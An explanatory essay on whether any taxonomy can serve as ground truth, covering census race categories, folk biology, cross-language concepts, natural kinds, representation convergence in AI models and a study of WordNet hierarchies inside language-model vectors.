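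Under the proposal, the American Community Survey could still ask about race, and the bureau could take people's race from other government records. But Contreras notes that the bureau has not said whether those records would replace people's own answers in the 2030 figures. Civil rights advocates object that officials would then have more power to decide a person's race, and that the data would be less accurate.

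### Negotiated does not mean false

People negotiated the official categories in these histories, but that does not make the categories fictions. Governments also negotiated the length of the metre, and a carpenter can still be wrong about a plank's length in metres. Specialists bargained over how to divide lymphomas, but their bargain does not determine whether patients in one category respond to the same treatment.

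Bowker and Star say that every category favours some point of view over another, and that this is unavoidable and "not bad, but dangerous". They study whatever people call a classification and follow its consequences. This is a good way to find out whom a scheme harms, but it cannot show which categories are accurate. They also chose apartheid as an extreme case, so it is weak evidence of how often official schemes do such damage.

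The American experiment shows that people can negotiate a scheme and still test it. OMB found that one set of questions left fewer people in "Some Other Race" than another, and this finding did not require OMB to believe that its categories existed in nature. The test measured how well the categories served their stated purpose of recording how people identify themselves, so a scheme with another purpose would need a different test.

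The sociology establishes that an official label records a decision someone made under a particular rule. Suppose a researcher trained a model on photographs of South Africans and their official races under apartheid. The model might well agree with the register for most people, because officials relied heavily on appearance. A high score would show that the model had learned how officials sorted people, but not that South Africans came in four natural kinds. It would also reveal little about the borderline cases, where boards and judges disagreed and a decision could break up a family.

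To interpret such labels, a researcher has to know whether they record how people identify themselves or how others perceive them. Some commenters on the American standard pointed out that a stranger's guess at someone's race is not always less useful than the person's own answer. In a study of discrimination, the guess can be better evidence, because people who discriminate act on the race they perceive. Critics of ImageNet's labels for people objected to a different use, in which strangers' guesses stood in for identity.

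Whether a label is correct also depends on the date of the standard. If a dataset labels an American whose family comes from Egypt as "white", that label is correct under the 1997 standard. A model that answered "Middle Eastern or North African" would be marked wrong under that standard but right under the 2024 one.

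## Do people share one set of categories?

A taxonomy written by a few people could still be a fair standard if everyone else shared its categories. People do agree about a lot. They tend to prefer a middle level of generality, and even very different societies arrange plants and animals in similarly shaped hierarchies. They agree less about what belongs in a category, what to call it and which things are most alike. Researchers have found these differences between languages, between occupations and among people who speak the same language.

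### The level people prefer

The best-known evidence for agreement is Eleanor Rosch's work on the basic level, the level of "apple" or "chair", which WordNet does not mark. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) reports that in her feature-listing test, people gave an average of 3 common features for furniture, 9 for categories such as tables, and only 10.3 for narrower ones such as kitchen tables. Unlike furniture in general, tables also have similar outlines and are used with much the same movements.

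Rosch's first experiments covered only nine small hierarchies of familiar things, but Hollink and colleagues cite later experiments that found a basic level for events, landscape features and sounds. Hollink and colleagues suggest that the basic level is so widespread because it depends on the human body, which limits what people can perceive and how they can move.

People still disagree about particular cases. The two annotators who labelled Hollink and colleagues' 518 synsets both co-wrote the study and followed the same written instructions, yet they differed on 65. One thought "berry" was the basic level, while the other chose "strawberry" and "blackberry". Expertise matters too, since specialists can sort things in their own field into narrow categories as quickly as into basic ones.

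People also regard some members of a category as better examples than others, which psychologists call typicality. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* gives the example of a blackbird, which is closer than a penguin to the prototypical bird. One influential theory holds that concepts are built around such prototypes. An is-a link cannot record this difference because it classifies penguins and blackbirds equally as birds. A model with lower confidence that penguins are birds may resemble people in this respect, but under a strict hierarchy the lower confidence is scored as an error.

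### The ranks of folk biology

The anthropologist Brent Berlin found agreement on a larger scale. He studied how people in traditional societies classify plants and animals, and concluded that they all use a small number of distinct levels, or ranks. Atran (1998), in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, describes five:

| Rank | Animals | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Folk kingdom | Animal | Plant |
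| Life form | Bird, fish, mammal | Tree, bush |
| Generic species | Robin, shark, dog | Oak, holly |
| Folk specific | Poodle | White oak |
| Folk varietal | Toy poodle | Swamp white oak |

Most categories in any folk system belong to the generic species rank. They usually have short names, and people in small-scale societies learn and recognise them most easily. Folk systems have far fewer levels than WordNet, which has twelve above "bronco".

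Atran writes that "ranks are universal, but the taxa they contain are not," so two societies can have the same ranks but group plants and animals differently. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala, for example, put bats in the same life form as birds. They also distinguish red mahogany from white, although the red kind looks no redder. They prefer the red kind for its deeper grain, and they traditionally associate red with the east wind, which brings rain.

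Rosch and Berlin also disagreed about which categories of living things are basic. Berlin's work suggested "maple" and "trout", but Rosch's American students treated "tree" and "fish", one rank higher, as basic. This may be because the students knew little about nature. In another study, American students on a nature walk identified 75% of the species they saw only as "tree".

Atran and colleagues tested which rank of category people rely on when they make predictions, comparing 12 Itza' Maya with 21 people raised in Michigan. They told each person that all members of a category had an unfamiliar property, such as susceptibility to an invented disease, then asked whether all, a few or none of the members of a broader category had it too. Among the Itza', 49% of answers extended a property from a folk-specific category, such as red squirrels, to the whole generic species. People in both groups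 were much less willing to generalise when the broader category was a life form, such as "mammal" or "tree". Coley and colleagues found the same pattern among students at Northwestern University.

Coley and colleagues explain this by separating what people know from what they expect. A student who cannot tell a beech from an elm may still expect the important biological differences to lie between beeches and elms. Names help create that expectation, because "red oak" includes the word "oak", whereas "oak" does not include the word "tree". If this is right, no single level is basic for every purpose. The same student may prefer "tree" for naming and "oak" for predicting. A researcher marking the basic level in WordNet would therefore have to decide which use mattered.

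The similarity between two such different groups is striking, and shared schooling is unlikely to explain it. But thirty-three people from two societies are weak evidence for a claim about everyone. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran warn against generalising from the "standard populations" that psychologists usually study in industrialised countries. The students who called everything a tree may have been the unusual group here. Whether people converge on species because nature is divided that way is a separate question.

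### How work and surroundings change a taxonomy

In a 1997 study, López, Atran and colleagues asked Itza' Maya and Michigan students to sort their local mammals by similarity. Within each group, people sorted the animals consistently enough to show a shared taxonomy. Both taxonomies resembled the scientific one and departed from it in similar ways. But the Itza' made finer distinctions and gave more weight to where and how the animals live.

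The two groups also reasoned differently. The students tended to think that a disease found in two very different mammals was more likely to affect all mammals than one found in two similar mammals. The Itza' did not show this tendency and often reasoned from ecology instead. Their answers are sensible because a disease can spread between unrelated animals that share a habitat, but a researcher who used the students' answers as ground truth would mark the Itza' wrong.

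This comparison cannot separate culture from expertise, since the Itza' also knew far more about the animals. Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997) came closer by asking taxonomists, landscape workers and park maintenance workers, all from the Chicago area, to sort trees. The taxonomists and maintenance workers both used physical features but weighted them differently. The landscape workers sorted the trees largely by their uses in a landscape.

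However, when the researchers asked about properties that trees might share, the landscape workers did not rely on their own practical groups. They apparently had more than one way of classifying trees and chose one to suit the task. A single sorting test would have recorded only one of these classifications as the workers' taxonomy.

Typicality also varies with experience. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 kinds of tree by how good an example of a tree each was. The experts gave higher ratings to tall trees and lower ratings to weedy ones, while the novices favoured trees they had heard of. Similarity to other trees, which many theories use to predict typicality, did not explain either group's ratings. People who agree on what counts as a tree can therefore still differ on which trees are the best examples.

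### The same things in other languages

Barbara Malt and colleagues (1999) showed 60 household containers to speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese, and asked them to name each one. Grouping the objects by their most common name gave 7 categories in English, 15 in Spanish and 5 in Mandarin. One Mandarin word covered 40 of the 60 objects, including many that English speakers divided between "bottle" and "jar".

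The three groups agreed much more closely when they sorted the containers by similarity. They apparently saw much the same resemblances but drew the boundaries between names in different places. This matters for any taxonomy based on one language's vocabulary, such as WordNet. An answer key that separates bottles from jars would count the Mandarin category as an error, even though Mandarin speakers perceive the containers much as English speakers do.

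Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, made a much larger comparison, of 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They did not question speakers, but compared how people use the words in writing:

1. They took the words for each meaning from a database of dictionaries for northern Eurasia.
2. From each language's Wikipedia, a program worked out a list of numbers for every word, so that words used in similar contexts had similar numbers.
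3. For each word, they found its 100 closest neighbours and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were equally close to the word's own translation. They measured this with a correlation, *r*.

They ran the comparison in both directions for each pair of languages and averaged the results:

alignment = ½ (*r* from language 1 to language 2 + *r* from language 2 to language 1)

"Beautiful" is an example of a word with low alignment between languages. One of its closest English neighbours is "colourful", with a similarity of 0.55, but the French equivalents, *beau* and *multicolore*, have a similarity of only 0.22.

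Words for numbers, times and close relatives aligned best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28, and "feather" and "branch" 0.12. When the researchers matched English with itself, using two different collections of text, the average score was 0.53. "Dog" therefore has a fairly stable meaning across languages, but "feather" does not. This fits poorly with the view that languages simply label divisions anyone can see, because feathers are at least as visible as family relationships or days of the week.

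Some of the variation must come from the method, which measures what people write about feathers, not what they recognise as a feather. The scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings of how well Dutch and English words translate each other (*r* = 0.33). But random error would not explain why words aligned better between societies that shared more of 92 non-linguistic traits, such as marriage customs and ways of getting food. This pattern held even after Thompson and colleagues controlled for distance and the languages' shared history.

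In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis et al. (2023) found that concrete meanings varied less than abstract ones across 35 languages. Thompson and colleagues had found no such relation, but both studies found that meanings differ more between cultures that are further apart. If Lewis et al. are right, a taxonomy of physical objects should carry over to other languages better than one of ideas or emotions.

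### Letting speakers choose the concepts

Even a perfect translation of ImageNet's categories would keep the original selection, including its 24 breeds of terrier. In *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (2021), Fangyu Liu and colleagues instead gave native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish a list of broad fields, such as food and clothing, and asked them to name concepts common in their own culture. Native speakers then found pictures of those concepts and wrote statements about pairs of pictures. In the resulting test, MaRVL, a model judges whether each statement is true.

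Models that did well on a similar English test did far worse on MaRVL, partly because researchers had trained them for the task in English. But they still did worse on English translations of the statements, which suggests that the unfamiliar concepts and pictures also caused difficulty. These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The procedure for building MaRVL is of more lasting interest because it shows that researchers can build such a collection without starting from English nouns. However, the researchers still chose the taxonomy's broad fields, and the speakers chose only what went into them.

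### Many versions of a penguin

Speakers of one language differ too. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about animals and half about politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about a single animal or politician, like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" The researchers asked every question twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing.

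The researchers then grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical method that is biased toward few clusters and adds one only if the differences are too large to be explained by people's inconsistency. With roughly 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. They estimated that the whole population holds 6 to 50 versions per word, based on a formula ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet caught. The chance that two random people shared a version ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

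A second experiment used different questions and gave similar results. About 1,000 people judged whether features applied to an animal or a politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Marti and colleagues also put average agreement between people at 50%, but this figure is hard to interpret because two people answering two-way questions at random would agree just as often. The averages for single words go as low as 33%, which would be impossible for a large group if the figure simply counts matching answers. The clusters are better evidence, because the method behind them allows for inconsistent answers.

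People can agree on which animals are penguins and still have different concepts of "penguin". One person may think of penguins mainly as birds and another mainly as sea animals. The experiments tested how people relate one concept to others, and a hierarchy comparison tests the same thing in a model. On that evidence, a model that places penguins near seals may match some people better than others.

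People hardly noticed these differences. When asked how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers, they guessed around two-thirds, whether most people agreed with them or almost nobody did. Anyone who writes a taxonomy from intuition may likewise overestimate how many people share their judgments. WordNet's lexicographers took this risk when they judged which links native speakers would accept.

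### What disagreement does to a model's score

In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured how much people disagree with each other and how well AI models score on the same task. They collected 72 published surveys of research on language models, each of which arranges the papers it covers in a hierarchy of topics. They gave the models the titles and abstracts of each survey's papers, asked for a hierarchy, and compared it with the published one, which served as the expert reference. For 10 of the surveys, two people familiar with the field did the same task independently, without seeing the reference.

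One measure, the adjusted Rand index, looks only at which papers end up in the same group. It counts the pairs of papers that both sorters put together, and corrects for luck:

ARI = (*N* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

*N* is the number of such pairs, *E* is the number expected by chance, and *M* is the number there would be if the two sortings matched perfectly. The index averages 0 for random sortings and is 100% for identical groups. A second measure, Sem-Path, compares the chain of category names above each paper.

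| Comparison | Same groups (ARI) | Similar chains of categories (Sem-Path) |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 22.9% | 50.6% |
| The two people with the expert | 46.3% | 53.9% |
| Models with the expert | 35.8% | 28.2% |
| Models with each other | 46.0% | 47.8% |

On the grouping measure, the models agreed with the expert more than the two people agreed with each other. One person scored 70% against the expert and the other 23%, a large difference that the average does not show. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a difference on this measure, against a single reference, is not a difference in quality, although someone who saw only the 23% score might think the models sorted papers better than people do.

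A simple calculation shows how a model can match people better than they match one another. Suppose that 60% of speakers call a tomato a vegetable and 40% call it a fruit. Two speakers chosen at random will agree with probability

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

A model that always answers "vegetable" will agree with a random speaker 60% of the time, while two random speakers agree with each other 52% of the time. The model does better because it always gives the most common answer, which takes no extra information about tomatoes. No model can average more than 60% if the answer key is one random speaker's answer. If the key is the majority's answer, a model can score 100%, but four in ten speakers are marked wrong.

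Disagreement between people does not explain every low score. On the chains of categories, the two people were much closer to each other and to the expert than the models were. Part of the gap was due to the models building shallower hierarchies, but people still scored 13 points higher than a leading model after Zhang and colleagues corrected for depth. Much of the remaining gap concerns the category names. When the researchers kept the expert's names and shuffled the papers among the categories at random, the resulting hierarchy still scored 77%, far above any model.

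The human scores also need some caution. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, a human hierarchy groups the papers just as the expert's does and differs mainly in wording, with "Tool Development" in place of "Tool Creation". Participants were told not to look up the surveys, but the checks for independence compared them only with each other, so they could not rule out that someone remembered a published hierarchy.

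Ten surveys and two people are too few to set a general standard for human agreement, but giving people the same test as a model would make the model's score against WordNet easier to interpret. A model that gets 80% of the is-a links right has done poorly if people get 95%. If people get only 75%, the model may have learned WordNet's particular choices better than most speakers know them.

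## Does the world itself settle which taxonomy is right?

If people disagree about categories, facts about the world might still settle which ones are right. A jeweller can be wrong about whether a ring is gold, because the metal's structure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A taxonomy could be right in the same way if things in the same category really are more alike than things in different ones, but it is hard to say what makes two things alike.

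### Why similarity needs weights

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every possible property counts equally, any two different things share exactly as many properties as any other two, so counting shared properties this way can't measure similarity. He named the result the theorem of the ugly duckling. As Blumson (2022) recounts in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, this way of counting would make an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans.

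The proof is short. Imagine a world that contains only a salmon, a dolphin and a dog. A property either applies or doesn't apply to each of the three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Properties with the same pattern count as one, since they group the animals in the same way. Here is an example of each:

| Property | Salmon | Dolphin | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a backbone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
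| Lives in water | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is a mammal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has no blowhole | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has gills | Yes | No | No |
| Has a blowhole | No | Yes | No |
| Has four legs | No | No | Yes |
| Can fly | No | No | No |

The salmon, the dolphin and the dog all have backbones. The salmon and the dolphin also both live in water, the dolphin and the dog are both mammals, and the salmon and the dog both lack blowholes, so each pair shares two properties.

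With *n* things there are 2ⁿ patterns. Two things share a property only if both have a "yes" for it. Each of the other *n* − 2 things can have either a "yes" or a "no", so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. In a world of ten things, that is 256 out of 1,024.

Blumson argues that logic alone can't supply a rule to exclude properties like "has no blowhole", which may look like a cheat. "Foreign" and "local" are each the negation of the other, so logic doesn't determine which is the negative property. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties joined by "and" but rejected those formed with "not" or "or". Blumson shows that this would leave each thing with only one property. For example, "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and square", so a ban on "or" also excludes "red".

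Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but give some more weight than others:

similarity = weight of the shared properties ÷ weight of all the properties that either thing has

If all eight properties have a weight of 1, every pair scores 2/6, or one third. If "is a mammal" has a weight of 5, the dolphin scores 0.6 with the dog and 0.2 with the salmon. Giving the 5 to "lives in water" instead reverses the two scores.

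The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought the weight each property gets in a similarity judgment reflects what matters to people, which changes with the context. David Lewis thought some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone's interests. Even if Lewis was right, there might be no fact about whether a dolphin is more like a salmon or a dog. *Objective overall resemblance* (2025) discusses an account on which many things are incomparable in this way.

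One reason to think the weights aren't simply up to us is that some properties predict new cases better than others. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the ugly duckling as related to a puzzle of Goodman's. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but anyone who expects the later ones to be blue will be wrong.

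### Kinds held together by causes

The philosopher Richard Boyd built a theory of categories on this fact. John Locke held that nature makes things similar and different, but that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". Boyd (1991) points out in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* that if Locke were right, it would be hard to learn from experience. If "gold" were an arbitrary collection of metals, a goldsmith who melted one piece would learn nothing about the next.

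In Boyd's theory, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some causal process keeps together. Dogs tend to have fur, four legs and a keen sense of smell because they inherit these from common ancestors and breed with one another. A dog with three legs is still a dog, because no single property in the cluster is essential.

This suggests that a property should get more weight if, for causal reasons, it brings many others with it. "Is a mammal" deserves a large weight because hair, warm blood and milk usually come with it, while "has no blowhole" deserves almost none. *Scientific kinds* (Ereshefsky and Reydon, 2014) reports that Boyd's theory was becoming the received view in the philosophy of science, but objects that it neglects many kinds.

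But causes sometimes support more than one grouping. *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears* (Taylor, 2019) describes a population of bears on three Alaskan islands that descends from female polar bears and male brown bears and can breed with both. Biologists who define a species by interbreeding put the island bears, polar bears and brown bears in one species. Those who define it by how animals live in their environment group the island bears with brown bears but not polar bears. Interbreeding explains how bears with brown fur came to have the mitochondrial DNA of polar bears, while a shared way of life helps explain why some traits spread. These are two of at least 32 definitions of a species available to biologists.

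### Is a whale a fish?

The philosopher John Dupré thinks we should expect this variety. He writes, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Robert Wilson, that there is "no God-given, unique way to classify" the products of evolution. In his view, the best way depends on both the organisms and the purpose. Dupré calls this view promiscuous realism, meaning that the categories are real but there are many overlapping sets of them. In a reply to Wilson, Dupré (1996) grants that biologists might one day agree on a single concept of species, but he thinks the evidence is against it.

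In *Are Whales Fish?*, Dupré argues that no scientific category matches the word "fish." Dictionaries mention gills and cold blood, but some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water, and one lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills. Ancestry doesn't define the group either, since a shark and a salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, adds that if "fish" meant a whole branch of the family tree, all mammals would be fish too, including dogs as well as dolphins.

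Boyd's theory gives only limited support to "fish" as a category. Fast swimming favours a streamlined body, which gives the category some causal basis. But Dupré notes that a dolphin looks much more like a tuna than either looks like a seahorse, so a category based on this cause would include dolphins and might exclude seahorses.

Dupré concludes that scientists discovered that whales are mammals but did not discover that they aren't fish. Teachers could have told children that whales are "mammalian fish". Whales are not fish today because educated speakers no longer call them fish, and Dupré thinks those speakers changed their usage for a bad reason. Usage was still unsettled in 1818, when a dispute reached court after an inspector of fish oil demanded fees for inspecting barrels of whale oil. *On Whales and Fish* (Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña, 2020) reports that the jury sided with the inspector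 against the experts.

Taxonomies can serve different purposes, but Taylor rejects one if it fails at its own purpose or if a rival serves that purpose better. Astrologers count the sun and moon as planets, but their scheme fails at its purpose because it doesn't predict people's lives. Taylor thinks we should also drop "fish", from everyday speech as well as biology. That seems too strict, because the word works well for cooks and fishmongers.

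*Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, another LessWrong essay, gives the best case for moving dolphins out of "fish". It grants that the old grouping may have been good enough for sailors, but argues that classing dolphins with monkeys and horses predicts much more about them. That is a fact about dolphins and doesn't depend on what people agree on. It is decisive for someone who wants to predict as much as possible about an animal, but less so for someone who only wants to know where to look for it. Once people choose a purpose, the world determines how well each grouping serves it.

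The same goes for the language model that placed the dolphin under "cetacean" and then "fish". Its answer is wrong by current usage and gives the wrong idea of the dolphin's anatomy. But zoologists have not discovered a kind called "fish" that the model failed to learn.

### Race and gender

Boyd extends the theory to social categories. Hacking had objected that, because of the looping effect, the boundaries of these categories depend partly on how we classify. Boyd agrees that social and natural properties differ in important ways. But he argues that if a category matters in explanations, investigators still have to find out what unites its members and can't settle it by convention.

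On this view, a racial category can be real without a biological basis. Under apartheid, anyone who knew a person's official race could predict a lot about that person's life because of the law and its enforcement, not because of physical traits such as hair or earlobes. Hacking is right that officials created this pattern by classifying people, and Boyd is right that someone could be mistaken about the pattern once it existed. But a category's predictive power is no reason to keep it, especially when the predictions come true because the category harms people.

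Dupré's approach would allow a word such as "woman" to cover several categories. A clinic that invites people for cervical screening needs to know who has a cervix. As with race, a study of discrimination needs to know how others perceive people, and a survey of identity needs to know how people describe themselves. These groups largely overlap, but where they differ, how to classify someone depends on the purpose.

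In 2000, the philosopher Sally Haslanger asked what we want the concepts of gender and race for. She wanted to fight injustice, so her definitions pick out the people who suffer it. In her account, roughly, a woman is someone others subordinate because they take her body as evidence of a female role in reproduction, and racial groups are those that others rank in a social hierarchy because they take the members' bodies as evidence of ancestry from a particular region.

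By this definition, a woman whom nobody subordinates is not a woman, which few English speakers would accept. Haslanger accepts it because the definition is meant to serve a political purpose, not to record usage. The philosopher Katharine Jenkins raises a more damaging objection, which is a version of Taylor's first test. She argues that the definition leaves out trans women whom others don't perceive as female, so it fails some of the people a feminist definition should serve.

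We could also define "fish" by our aims. Dupré observes that people who will eat a tuna sandwich often recoil from a whale steak, so a campaigner against whaling has a reason not to call whales fish. He doubts that this explains the change in usage, since people stopped calling whales fish long before many worried about eating them. Biology can't show whether the campaigner's aim is good, and whether there are moral facts that could is a separate question.

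### Do capable learners find the same concepts?

These disputes would matter less if every capable learner ended up with the same concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that they largely do. Wentworth's summary, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, starts from the observation that little of the information about one part of the world matters far away from it. For example, an engineer can use the pressure of the gas in a tank to predict how hard it will push on a piston, without knowing the position of every molecule. Wentworth suggests that most human concepts are short summaries of this kind, and that minds with very different designs would arrive at roughly the same ones.

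*Natural Latents* (2025) works out when two agents can be sure of translating their concepts. A natural latent is an underlying quantity that explains what several observations have in common and that an agent can work out even if some of the observations are missing. For example, if a room has ten thermometers, its temperature explains why their readings agree, and any few of them are enough to estimate it. The paper proves that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient to guarantee translation. It doesn't follow that "bird" or "furniture" meets them, and the agents would still have to find out which words refer to which quantities.

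In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a similar claim about neural networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from pictures and another from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this more carefully:

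1. They took 1,024 pictures, each with a matching text. They ran the pictures through image models and the texts through language models, and compared 204 pairs of models.
2. They measured how similarly the two models in each pair arranged the items. Global measures compare the whole arrangement. Local measures compare only neighbours, for example by checking whether a picture's ten nearest pictures match the ten nearest texts of its own text.
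3. They shuffled the items so that pictures and texts no longer matched, and measured again many times to see how much similarity chance alone would produce.

This last step matters because some scores rise with a model's size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Global measures give higher chance scores to models with longer lists of numbers, whereas the chance score for ten neighbours is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the length of the lists. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and models with more layers are more likely to produce a lucky match.

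Gröger and colleagues therefore rescaled each score *s* on measures that run up to 1:

calibrated score = (*s* − *τ*) ÷ (1 − *τ*), or 0 if *s* is below *τ*

Here *τ* is a threshold that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. If *τ* is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

The correction removed most of the evidence for global convergence. The correlation between language model ability and CKA, a common global measure, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Better models increasingly matched on which items were close together, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

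In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that applying the correction to the best match among many layers can itself remove the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the global and local measures also differ in what they compare, which makes the contrast between them harder to interpret.

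*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. This is the opposite of what one would expect if training brought models towards a common picture of reality, as the Platonic hypothesis holds. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared designs and shared data. Gröger and colleagues found CKA unreliable, but their concern was differences in model size, which training doesn't change. The result concerns only language models, so it can't explain why language and image models represent the same items as neighbours.

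Some of that agreement may come from human influence on the training data. In Gröger and colleagues' test, one family of image models had trained on ImageNet's WordNet labels, and the CLIP models had trained on captions. When these models agree with a language model, the agreement may only reflect similarities between two sets of human descriptions. The MAE and DINOv2 models are a better test because they learn from pictures without labels, though people still chose which photographs to take.

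### Would convergence give a taxonomy authority?

The argument that the world does settle this starts from the ugly duckling theorem. No learner can group things by similarity without favouring some properties, and there are vastly many ways to do so. If learners with different designs and different data still favour the same properties, their agreement needs an explanation. The causal structure of the world is a good candidate, because a learner predicts new cases better if it finds Boyd's clusters of causally linked properties. Itza' Maya and Michigan students sorted mammals in similar ways, which is some evidence for the same explanation.

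Agreement between models, like agreement between witnesses, is impressive only if they reached it independently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *An Ontology of Representations*, another LessWrong essay, argues that it is "the human-scale world as filtered through human instruments and theories". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It allows a more modest reading, that models converge on the statistics of whatever produced their data, which for image models includes photographers who take far more pictures of blue jays than of green jays. Models can also converge on mistakes, as the larger image models seem to have done with some of ImageNet's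 wrong labels.

Dupré raises the same doubt about people. If everyday categories keep moving closer to scientific ones, Dupré thinks the reason will be the "hegemonic power" of science and not the discovery of one objective scheme. That may be too cynical about "mammal", which spread from biology into ordinary speech, since knowing that an animal is a mammal lets us predict a lot about it. But it is a fair warning against treating agreement among people, or among models, as evidence for a taxonomy without asking where they got their categories.

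Even complete agreement about which things are most alike would leave much of a taxonomy undecided. Two models could agree on which household containers are most alike but divide them into different categories, as speakers of English, Spanish and Mandarin do. Knowing which things are most alike also isn't enough to determine how many levels a hierarchy should have.

Convergence would still be useful to alignment researchers even if the resulting category weren't the only correct one. If a model is likely to learn a category anyway, developers need fewer examples to teach it and can be more confident that the model will apply it to new cases as people do. *An Ontology of Representations* questions even this benefit, because models trained on other kinds of data or at other scales might converge on different categories.

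But some categories that people need are hard to learn. Poisonous mushrooms don't share one appearance or belong to one lineage, and the death cap looks like some edible species. A model that grouped mushrooms by looks might put the death cap with those species, and other models might agree. Foragers would still need the category "poisonous" because they want to eat mushrooms and survive, but they don't decide which mushrooms belong in it.

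## What does it show when a language model's concepts match WordNet?

A match with WordNet shows that a language model has learned many of the distinctions WordNet's lexicographers wrote down. It is much weaker evidence that the model arranges its concepts the way WordNet does. In the best-known study to report a match, researchers compared WordNet with random groupings of words, so another sensible taxonomy might have matched just as well.

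Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) report this match in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They looked for WordNet's is-a links inside two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which newer models have since replaced.

### How a category becomes a vector

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary and stores a vector, here a list of 2,048 numbers, for each of them. It also turns the text so far into a vector of the same length. To score a possible next token, the model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. A higher dot product makes the token more likely:

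probability of a token ∝ exp(text vector · token vector)

Park and colleagues asked what vector could represent "animal". Adding it to the text vector should make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. If it also made "dog" more likely relative to "cat", it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog". So every animal word must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and every other word must have a dot product of 0 once the researchers have chosen a suitable zero point. Like an is-a link, this ideal doesn't represent some birds as more typical than others. Park and colleagues expected real models to match it only approximately.

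The right angles follow from the same requirement. Two vectors are at right angles when their dot product is 0, so that moving along one changes nothing along the other. The "animal" vector must not affect the choice between mammals and birds, so it has to be at right angles to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors. It also has to be at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal", because that step separates mammals from other animals. Here is a toy version with three numbers instead of 2,048:

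animal = (1, 0, 0)

mammal = (1, 1, 0)

bird = (1, 0, 1)

Each specific category keeps the "animal" part and adds something of its own. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with "animal" is 0. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" still point partly in the same direction, with a cosine of 0.5. Cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors with opposite directions.

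Whether two vectors are at right angles also depends on how one measures the space. Park and colleagues first "whitened" the token vectors, shifting and stretching them so that the vocabulary as a whole spreads out equally in every direction. Three of the researchers had argued earlier that whitening puts concepts that can vary independently, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, at right angles. Without the stretching, WordNet's categories did not show the predicted right angles.

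### What they found in Gemma and LLaMA-3

For each synset, Park and colleagues collected every word below it in WordNet, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. They then estimated each synset's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%.

Only the held-out words can show that the words in a category have something in common. A category of 50 words leaves 35 for the estimate, and in 2,048 dimensions, for almost any 35 words, however arbitrary the list, there is a vector that has the same dot product with all of them.

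On a scale where a full member scores 1, the held-back words averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-back words' average also fell to about 0.

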